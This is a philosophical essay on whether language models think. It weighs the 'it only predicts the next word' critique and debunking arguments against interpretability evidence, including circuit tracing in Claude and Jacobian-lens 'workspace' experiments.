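
If the calculator has a ten-digit display, it gives exactly the same answers as the table with 10²⁰ entries, ignoring sums too long to fit. We call the calculator's method general because its circuits do the same thing for every digit, so a manufacturer could make a longer version by repeating them. Generality in this sense is a fact about mechanism, so a test score can only be evidence of it.

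Millière and Rathkopf can accept that the calculator is competent at addition, since their criterion concerns competence at a task and they do not offer it as a definition of thinking. Someone who wants to use it to define thinking has to add something, most obviously breadth. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, particularly new ones. The calculator does not meet this definition because it can do only a few things, and because we have to recognise that a problem calls for addition. If Ruth buys food for three cats and two dogs, the calculator can't work out what to add.

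Breadth requires many abilities and a way to choose among them and combine them when a problem is new. People do this when they realise halfway through a calculation that a diagram would be easier. A telephone with a thousand apps can't do it, so even if each app is perfectly general in its own way, the telephone is not obviously closer to thinking than a calculator is. A system that did it across many subjects would have a much stronger claim to be thinking than one with a single general method.

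Block imagined a robot whose computer contains a complete description of your psychology and works out from it what you would do in each situation. The robot would be as flexible as you are, but Block doubted that manipulating descriptions of your thoughts would itself be thinking. If he was right, no amount of generality would be sufficient for thought. But Block later told Shieber that this went too far. The robot's computer would have to keep track of everything you believe and update it as you would, so the original complaint against the table, that its processing lacked richness, would hardly apply.

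A thinker doesn't need a general method for everything, either. A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 isn't multiplying when she says so, but she may be thinking hard a moment later about how to share out 56 sweets. Similarly, a language model that repeats a stored answer to a famous puzzle isn't reasoning, but this tells us little about what it does with an unfamiliar puzzle. A critic who relies on E2 therefore has to show that the model uses L for the task in question, since one example of memorisation doesn't show that it uses L for every task.

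## The claim that a language model only predicts the next word

Many critics say that language models do not think because they only predict the next word. This is the most common form of P3, the premise that models lack the mechanism by which people think. Other critics say that a model only multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Both descriptions are true without the word "only". A model's calculations consist largely of matrix multiplications and produce a probability for each possible next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) neutrally describes a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token".

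Producing one token at a time does not by itself limit which texts a model can produce. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes repeated next-token prediction as statistically equivalent to generating the full document. It also proves that if some test can distinguish a model's text from real text, the model's next-token predictions can still improve. Suppose the puzzles in the training text come with correct solutions and a model's puzzles often come with wrong ones. Checking the solutions would help distinguish the two, so the model could improve its predictions by getting more solutions right. The theorem does not specify what process a model would use to do so.

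### What the critics claim

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known version of the claim. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. Bender and her co-authors wrote that a model's text has no "communicative intent" behind it and does not draw on any picture of the world or of what a reader is thinking. Their reason was that the models had learned from text alone, without ever exchanging thoughts with anyone. On their view, readers who find meaning in the text supply it themselves.

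They were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors, more than a year before ChatGPT. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this was one part of a wider critique, which also covered the models' size, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. Others later turned the phrase into a general theory of what language models are.

Bender has not softened her position since. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classifies language models as "synthetic media generating machines" and says the assumption that learning and intelligence are computable is unfounded. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise people to describe a system by what they build or use it to do, and to avoid "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition".

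In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a name for a mistake in logic. She says people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. That is a bad inference, but the case for thinking in current models does not have to rely on it. For example, the program that checked the Riemann proof did not take fluency into account.

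Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models*, first drafted in December 2022, distinguishes the "bare-bones" model from the systems that developers build around it. When we give a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can likewise know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" states no fact. He urges care with words like "thinks" because they hide the mechanism and encourage people to treat the systems as human.

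In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that many readers misread his earlier paper as claiming that a language model is nothing more than a predictor. He was asking when a word such as "belief" is appropriate, and he regrets writing that tasks requiring intelligence can be "reduced to" prediction rather than "cast as" prediction. He still thinks it misleading to say that a bare model has beliefs, because it does nothing until someone puts it to use. The word suits a simple chatbot better, but a chatbot can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. The word becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, tools and perhaps a robot body. By this standard, it suits the agents of 2026, which run code and respond to the results, much better than the chatbots he first wrote about.

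The computer scientist Cal Newport has also changed his view somewhat. In a 2023 article for The New Yorker, which Cappelen and Dever quote, he wrote that ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time" and that it imitates rather than creates. In a later blog post, *When it Comes to AI*, he accepts that networks like the one behind ChatGPT can encode "an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge", but still denies that a model can want, plan or learn anything, on the grounds that the same unchanging network produces every word.

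In the post, Newport mainly advises looking inside the system before drawing conclusions from its behaviour. He criticises the biologist Bret Weinstein for likening a language model to a baby and inferring that it will become conscious, and compares this inference to attributing lightning to the gods. The advice is good, but it does not support everything he concludes. A chess program's code stays the same throughout a game, yet the program compares possible lines of play before it moves. An unchanging network could also plan, and we would have to examine its activity to find out whether it does.

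"It predicts the next word" specifies a model's input and output, which puts it at Marr's task level, and doesn't really describe what is inside the model. "It multiplies matrices" describes the arithmetic the computer uses to do the task. Neither description identifies the algorithm, the steps that lead from a particular set of clues to a particular answer. If M is an algorithm, establishing both descriptions does not yet establish P3.

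### From "is" to "is just"

Cappelen and Dever regard the usual form of the claim as a plain fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. "Just" is sometimes justified, as when a doctor says that a pill is just sugar, but only because we have reason to think that nothing else in the pill matters. A critic of language models needs a similar reason, which gives the following argument:

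- J1: Language models predict the next word.
- J2: The fact that they predict the next word fully explains everything they do.
- Conclusion: Language models just predict the next word.

Cappelen and Dever object that nobody knows how to establish J2. They also ask what "everything they do" includes. If it includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, the critic has admitted that models do these things. If it leaves them out, the critic has assumed the point in dispute, that models don't do them.

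This objection works against critics who simply assert J2. But a critic can avoid it by describing the evidence in neutral terms, such as "a certain string of words appeared on a screen", and then arguing that we can explain the string without mentioning thought. Scientists explained lightning this way without first assuming that there were no gods. Whether this works for language models depends on how good the explanation is.

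Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why hard-nosed critics stop at saying that a model only predicts words, when they could say that it only crunches numbers. They answer that developers optimised the network to predict words, so that is its function. But developers then train it further to answer questions and give advice, and by the same reasoning these become its functions too.

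They compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer started to add colours and adapt it for children. By their account, the company that makes WD-40 developed it to displace water and has not redesigned it as a lubricant, although people use it as one. Further training makes a language model more like Play-Doh, because it adapts the model for a new use.

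In 2022 Shanahan took the opposite view of further training, arguing that a model trained on human ratings is still a model of the distribution of words, only slightly skewed towards words that the raters like. This described the chatbots of the time reasonably well, but it fits less well when developers reward a model for proofs that a computer accepts. In basic training the network predicts the actual next word of an existing text, and a proof that nobody has written has no such word. The network still outputs probabilities for tokens, but the training has favoured tokens that lead to a correct proof, whether or not a person would have been likely to write them.

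The argument from function shows that "just a next-word predictor" poorly describes what these models are for, but it doesn't show that they think, since a pocket calculator is for adding and few people believe it thinks.

### Four ways to debunk

A debunking argument explains apparent evidence in a way that removes its value. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, you lose your reason for believing that the wall is red, though it may be red anyway. Philosophers call such information a defeater.

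In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues classify debunking arguments about language models in two ways. An argument may appeal to how developers trained the model or to how the model works now. It may also aim to show that a mental state is superfluous, because we can explain the behaviour without it, or that the mental state is excluded, because the model lacks something that the state requires. They give an example of each combination:

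| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model says it has experiences because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs, so we need not suppose that it has any | Understanding requires a history of communicating with other speakers, and a model has only learned to predict text |
| Appeal to mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next token, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs | Only something with a body can feel pain, and multiplying matrices involves no body |

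Superfluity arguments don't require P2, because they don't depend on any claim about what every thinker must have. They succeed only if the debunking explanation is better than the mental one and competes with it, so that anyone who accepts the first has to reject the second.

### Whether prediction competes with reasoning

If a model receives the words "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" and continues with "mortal", it has both predicted the next word and supplied the conclusion of a valid argument. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting the next word across a broad range of text partly consists of doing logic, arithmetic and the many other tasks that appear there. Similarly, saying that a student filled in a blank on an exam doesn't rule out that she worked out the answer.

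A competing explanation is that the model has stored this sentence, which appears in many textbooks. Shanahan gives a less familiar example, in which all squirgles are splonky, Gilfred is a squirgle, and it follows that Gilfred is splonky. A model that had never seen these words together could not choose "splonky" by counting how often it had followed them, because the count would be zero for every word. The model might instead apply a logical rule, or it might more crudely copy an adjective from earlier in the sentence. These are rival explanations, and both are compatible with the claim that the model predicted the next word.

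Shanahan found it harder to say whether models reason than whether they have beliefs. He trusts a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of the argument. He wrote that to fully trust a bare model's reasoning, we would have to reverse-engineer the model and find such a mechanism. A proof checker now offers another way to trust the result, but it doesn't show how the model reached it.

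When Ruth adds 27 and 38 and says "65", neurons fire and make her mouth move. We could in principle explain every movement without mentioning numbers, yet hardly anyone concludes that she only fired neurons and did not add. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human thought or explain why the two levels of explanation compete in a model but not in a person.

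Some philosophers worry that, on the first option, Ruth's thoughts may have nothing left to cause, since the firing of her neurons is enough to cause everything she does. Jerry Fodor thought that if wanting something were never responsible for reaching for it, practically all his beliefs would be false and it would be "the end of the world". Whatever the solution is, the problem arises for people as much as for models, so it can't show that only models fail to think.

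The comparison removes an objection to the claim that models reason, but it isn't evidence that they do. We have other reasons to believe that Ruth thinks, including what each of us knows about our own mind. Block's Coke machine also has a physical explanation, and the fact that such explanations can coexist with mental ones doesn't give the machine a mind.

### Whether it is the better explanation

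The debunking explanation is usually defended as simpler because it posits no mental states. Simplicity settles the choice between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that these are not. In one standard test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. If the model answers "the basket" because it can keep track of what people believe, we should expect it to handle other stories about mistaken beliefs. Knowing only that it predicts the next word gives us no reason to expect this, because "the box" would also have been a prediction of the next word.

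Critics can reply that the next-word explanation does make predictions, for instance that a small change to a story about someone's beliefs will make the model answer wrongly. But that prediction comes from the more specific hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, and that hypothesis needs evidence from failures on particular tasks. Next-word prediction alone doesn't imply it, because a model with a general grasp of other people's beliefs would also produce its answers by predicting the next word.

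Saying that a language model multiplies matrices is even less informative. A network with random weights also multiplies matrices, but it produces gibberish. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, dismissed prompt completion as "Exactly what your mobile phone does". But if a phone keyboard and Claude both complete prompts, prompt completion can't explain why only Claude can help prove a theorem.

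Lin describes GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genomics, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. All these systems contain a next-token predictor, so next-token prediction alone does not explain the difference. Even experts could not tell from the training what the models would be able to do. Shanahan writes on his web page *Large Language Models* that he would not have expected a network trained to predict words to be able to pick up a pattern from a few examples and continue it.

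Still, such explanations do predict some things, although Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that they predict nothing. Shanahan explains that a bare model may do badly if a user simply asks "What country is to the south of Rwanda?", because in ordinary text a question is not always followed by its answer. It does better if the prompt looks like the script of a conversation, with a name before each line, since scripts often contain questions and answers. Someone who knows how developers trained the model could predict this difference, which they probably couldn't do if they thought of the model only as a knowledgeable speaker. Knowing about the training therefore helps us predict how a model's performance depends on wording, but not which problems it can solve.

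### Reports of experience

Debunking works much better against what models say about their own feelings. People have written a great deal about being sad, so a network trained to continue human text will learn to produce sentences like "I feel sad" whether or not it feels anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in this case the explanation from training plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is conscious.

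Probability theory makes the point more exact. Let E be the report and H the hypothesis that the model has experiences. The strength of E as evidence for H depends on the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If the report is about equally likely whether or not H is true, the ratio is close to 1 and the report should hardly change our opinion. The training has removed one reason for believing H, but it hasn't shown that H is false. For the same reason, if developers train a model to say that it has no feelings, its denials are not good evidence either.

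A puzzle about which of three pets belongs to Ines, which to Omar and which to Ruth has six possible answers. If a model's answers had nothing to do with the clues, it would have a one-in-six chance of solving a new puzzle of this kind, and about one chance in 60 million of solving ten in a row. Ten correct answers are therefore very strong evidence that some process in the model responds to the clues. Training explains how that process came to exist, much as Ruth's schooling explains how she learned to add, but it does not make the process unnecessary.

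These figures are evidence only against guessing. They do not show whether the process follows a logical rule or relies on a judgment of similarity, as Buckner's lioness does.

The debunking argument also weakens a model's written explanations as evidence of thought, because the training text is full of similar explanations by people. A correct answer is better evidence than the explanation that accompanies it, unless the explanation contains steps we can check.

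### Arguments that rule thought out

Exclusion arguments have a stronger conclusion, which is that a model can't have a certain mental state, however well it behaves, because it lacks the right history or the right kind of body. They therefore need a premise like P2, with the history or the body in place of M.

Bender and colleagues deny that a language model's text can be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent what people believe and intend because doing so helps it predict what they write. Later training on human ratings makes this more plausible, because it rewards the network for producing what people prefer. The reply shows only that such representations are possible, but the argument against them requires that they be absent, and the form of the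 training data cannot establish that.

The argument also assumes that understanding must come from a history of conversation. A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam gives some support to the idea that history matters. He imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to depict him, so Putnam concluded that the line does not in itself represent him. But if an ant could draw Churchill from any angle on request, we would want to know how, and we couldn't dismiss the drawings as accidents just because it had never met him. Language models are more like this second ant, because they respond appropriately to a huge variety of requests.

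Grzankowski and colleagues think the prospects for exclusion arguments are "bleak", because cognitive science is too young for anyone to say confidently what each mental state requires. This is a fair criticism of people who claim to have shown that models understand nothing. It is less damaging to critics who say only that coherent text is not sufficient evidence of understanding.

The argument about pain has the same weakness. A language model on its own has no body, but researchers disagree about whether conscious experience requires one, and even if it does, thinking might not require one. Shanahan gives a better reason to connect bodies with belief, which is that a believer should be able to find things out and change its mind in response. But he accepts that this reason does not apply to logic, because an argument can be valid whatever it is about, as in the puzzle with zibs and wugs.

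## What has been found inside language models

P3, the premise that language models lack the mechanism by which people think, is a claim about what happens between a question and an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what happens there, partly by changing a network's internal activity and seeing how its output changes. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number in a running network, alter one, and run the network again from exactly the same starting point.

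### Addition as rotation

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a small transformer they had trained only to add whole numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the network first memorised its training examples and only later moved to a general method.

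The method places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one rotation after another. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. If each step of 1 turns a pointer by a 113th of a circle, 70 turns it by 223.0 degrees and 60 by 191.2. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

The network then scores every possible answer c. For a single pointer the score is:

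cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle for a step of 1. The cosine is 1 if the angle in the brackets comes to a whole number of turns, and smaller otherwise. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, which is one full turn, so the score is 1. But 18 scores 0.998, which is almost as good. The network therefore adds up the scores from several pointers that turn at different rates. Suppose there are three:

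| Turn for a step of 1 | Score for 17 | Score for 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14/113 of a circle | 1 | 0.71 |
| 41/113 of a circle | 1 | −0.65 |
| 52/113 of a circle | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 3 | −0.91 |

Now the right answer wins easily. The network can find where a + b lies on the circle without handling any digits, because of a rule from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

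Nobody learns to add this way at school. The network lacks the algorithm a child uses, so a version of P3 is true of it. But it uses the same few operations for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Its unfamiliar method would count against it only if addition had to be done digit by digit, and that claim would need its own argument.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that very similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. These networks also arrange the numbers in a circle, but average the two numbers' positions instead of combining the rotations. So a critic who knows a network's design and training data doesn't yet know its algorithm, and what researchers find in one model may not be true of another.

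### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, got from particular prompts to its answers. For 36 + 59 they found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

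A shopper may estimate a bill, and a teacher may spot a mistake from the last digit alone, but people seldom add by combining the two methods. At a coarse level of description, Claude and a schoolchild add in the same way, since both split the problem, work on the parts and combine the results. A more detailed description shows a difference, because the child can't finish the tens until she knows whether to carry, while Claude makes its estimate without first working out the carry. So whether P3 is true of Claude's addition depends on how much detail the critic includes in M.

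When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is not what the network did. Claude probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, by training on many of the explanations of carrying that people have written. Nobody had written down the parallel paths it used to add, which formed during training without anyone designing them.

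Claude's wrong explanation of how it adds doesn't show that it doesn't really add, or that there is no thinking behind its answers, any more than people's wrong explanations of their choices show that they didn't think. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare Claude's mistake with "choice blindness". In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed some of them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the exchange, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. They had still made a choice, presumably for some reason, but they were wrong about what that reason was.

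The comparison has a limit. Dehaene and colleagues think people do have real insight into their own thinking, but mostly into slow processes that go one step at a time. Carrying the 1 is such a process, so a person who adds on paper can usually say correctly how they did it. Claude explained its own addition incorrectly. This is evidence of a weakness in self-knowledge, which is a different capability from arithmetic, and a good reason not to settle how a model works by asking it.

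### Recalling one fact to reach another

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could have answered "Austin" because the two cities often occur together in text, or it could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

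A simple link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The experiment follows the form that Craver and colleagues recommend for finding the parts of a process. But the researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, working alongside the one through Texas. So a critic who says the model associates and a defender who says it infers may each be describing a process that contributed to the answer.

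### A workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a much larger set of such experiments. It builds on global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run without our noticing, such as those that keep us upright or parse a sentence. A small part of what they process enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Only then can we talk about it or reason with it deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for something in Claude that does the same job. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

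A transformer works through text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and changes. To see what the middle layers contribute, the researchers built a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It rests on an average:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the list of numbers at some middle layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The fraction measures how much a small change in h changes h_final, for the same token or for later ones. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts, then combined it with the network's last step, which turns the final list into a score for each token. This gives one pattern of activity for every token in the vocabulary. The pattern for "spider" is whatever generally makes the model more likely to write "spider", either next or later in the text, though it can be active when the model never writes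 the word. The J-space consists of combinations of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

The researchers then swapped one pattern for another and left the rest of the activity alone. These are some of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
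| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "fight" for "light" | The line ends in "morning light" instead of "coming fight" |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | "Spanish" for "French" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | The model goes on in fluent Spanish |

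The couplet shows planning on a small scale, one line ahead, by a network whose weights stayed the same throughout. The pattern for "fight" was active before the model had begun the second line, and swapping it changed a word that comes before the rhyme. So Cal Newport is wrong to argue that a language model can't plan because the same unchanging network produces every word.

On 50 questions that need an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model was using the middle step before it had the answer. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained a little of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at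 the same depth.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all at once. This suggests that several processes use the same representation. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has picked out the wrong patterns for them.

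Not everything Claude does depends on the J-space, as the Spanish passage shows. An earlier paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the character count as positions along curved surfaces, which the researchers compare to "place cells", neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In the later experiments, no such count appeared in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, but one did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. The model answered 46, and a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

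The researchers also suppressed the strongest J-space patterns. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage, but its score on the questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its working. Kambhampati's laboratory had shown that the content of a model's written steps sometimes makes no difference, but here writing them down seems to have partly replaced the J-space.

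### How human the workspace is

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that the experiments were testing, find many similarities between people and Claude. People can solve a problem in their heads while doing something else. When Claude was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space, though neither was in the sentence. People also need deliberate control to hold back an obvious response. The J-space researchers gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the first task, but it made Claude wrongly name France about five times as often in the second.

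Transformers also differ from brains. In the brain, activity circulates between distant areas and can keep a thought going for some time. In a transformer, information passes through the layers in one direction, once for each token, and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model produces. People hold three or four things in mind and soon lose them, whereas Claude can consult anything earlier in its input. Its J-space holds around 25 patterns at a time, but many overlap, and Dehaene and colleagues report a later estimate of about six distinct ideas.

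In the same collection of comments, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues question whether "global broadcast" is the right description. In the original theory, the workspace sends information to separate modules that each do a fairly sophisticated job on their own. Nobody has shown that Claude has such modules. It may instead have many circuits of every size, only some of which read the J-space.

How much this matters for P3 depends on what the critic takes M to be. If M is a limited store of information that many processes can use for reasoning and report, Claude has something very like it, and P3 is doubtful. If M includes activity that circulates through the brain, P3 is true of a single run of the network, but the critic would then have to explain why thinking needs the circulation itself and not just its effects. Dehaene and Naccache call the lack of circulation a key difference, but they suggest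 that the succession of layers, and the loop in which a model takes its own text as input, may partly make up for it.

Most of the evidence comes from one company's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who now leads research on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

### Concepts without a grammar

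The most promising candidate for M so far has been a rule that applies to thoughts because of how their parts fit together. Cognitive scientists once built such rules into programs directly. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) contrast these programs with language models, which store information as lists of numbers and whose design does not encourage symbols. They report that the models have nonetheless formed symbol-like representations of intermediate steps.

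The J-space offers some support. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of its J-space in successive layers, in the order the calculation requires. Replacing "France" with "China" is also rather like giving a variable a new value and recomputing every formula that contains it. Patterns in the J-space tend to be either strongly active or hardly active. Dehaene and Naccache would expect this of a system that imitates separate symbols with continuous quantities, though they say only that the parallel deserves more study.

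But a list of active concepts is not a thought, because it leaves out how the concepts are related. Suppose the J-lens shows "Ines", "parrot", "Omar" and "cat". The list would be the same whether the model represents Ines as keeping the parrot and Omar the cat, or the other way round. The J-space researchers acknowledge that the lens shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model connects them, and they think it plausible that there is further structure the lens can't detect. Since models respond differently to "Omar keeps the dog" and "Omar does not keep the dog", something inside them must register the difference. These experiments can't establish whether it is a rule of the kind that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe.

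### Untidy and missing structure

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the network's internal activity alone. The probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. The probe might learn the rules of Othello itself and reconstruct the board from traces of the moves. So the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as strong evidence that the network represents the board. But they also cite later work which found that the network relies partly on a collection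 of rules of thumb, and a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which models that did well on existing tests had internal representations of their task that varied in coherence.

A patchwork of rules of thumb is a more serious concern than an unfamiliar method, because it may fail on cases that none of the rules cover. But a system that has both rules of thumb and a representation of the board, as human players do, differs from one that has only the rules.

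Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, looked for human-like structure in models' outputs. They collected the papers of 217 AI researchers and tested whether models could approach a new topic as a particular researcher would. Another model scored the results out of five. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for sharing the researcher's basic assumptions when it had no information about the person, and 3.02 after reading their earlier papers on other topics. Papers on the same topic as the test raised this to 3.55. Qwen 3 showed the same pattern, with scores of 3.51, 3.51 and 4.07.

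On this measure, the models learned what a person thinks about a topic, but not a way of thinking that they could apply to another topic. The earlier papers did help a little on some other measures, such as avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised. The result is a reason for caution about using a model as a stand-in for a particular person. It has little bearing on P3, because most people can think, yet couldn't reproduce a colleague's way of thinking from that colleague's papers either.

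### What an internal representation can show

Cappelen and Dever believe that Claude reasons, but they don't want the case for this to rest on interpretability. They think finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system has a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow the rules of grammar without using them each time she speaks. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules. She rarely uses it to speak, and instead takes a sentence she remembers and changes a few words. When her brain is less busy, the module checks sentences made this way, and her brain adjusts any shortcut that breaks the rules. A scientist who observed her brain while she talked would find only shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever say she is still following the rules, because the rules shaped her shortcuts and set the standard for her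 sentences. A linguist who corrected her from time to time could replace the module.

A model that learns mathematics with the help of a proof checker is in much the same position, with the checker in place of the linguist. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model may be following those rules even if no single step inside it corresponds to a rule, so a critic could not establish P3 by failing to find such a step.

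I think the example works better for grammar than for reasoning. The rules of grammar determine which sentences are correct, regardless of how the speaker arrived at them, but an inference happens at a particular time. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the banana eater who thinks of yellow out of habit is no longer inferring, even though inference shaped the habit. Anyone who agrees will want to know what happens in a model as it answers, and interpretability is the obvious way to find out. Cappelen and Dever are right about the more modest point that a failure to find a step may mean only that researchers looked in the wrong place or used the wrong tool.

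Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation isn't sufficient, because researchers supply the label for what they find. Researchers who study a network that identifies animals may work out which image most strongly activates one part of it. The image looks like a dog's snout, so they say that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and it was the researchers who called it a snout. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this would not show that you were thinking about Argentina.

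Goldstein and Levinstein assess evidence from interpretability against five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. The Othello network meets the first two. As evidence of shared structure, they cite a 2022 experiment in which GPT-3, which had only processed text, was given numerical codes for shades of red and could then work out the codes for shades of blue. They credit language models with representations because of this evidence, but not yet with beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

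The Argentina-shaped neurons would fail these conditions, because rearranging them into the shape of Brazil would not change anything you said about South America. But swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed its answer about the number of legs, and swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to the ones for China. If the labels were only the researchers' way of talking, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they predicted these answers. Cappelen and Dever can still say that the conclusion depends partly on a theory of meaning, but they also accept that findings about mechanisms could support conclusions about thought when combined with philosophical argument. Goldstein and Levinstein provide such an argument, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

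The J-space experiments show that when Claude has to get from one fact to another through an intermediate one, changing the intermediate fact often, but not always, changes the conclusion to match. A good deal of what Claude writes doesn't depend on the J-space at all. On the other side of the debate, Sekatskaya (2026) goes too far in claiming, in *Against Coercion*, that the experiments "decisively establish" that processes functionally analogous to human deliberation determine what current models write.

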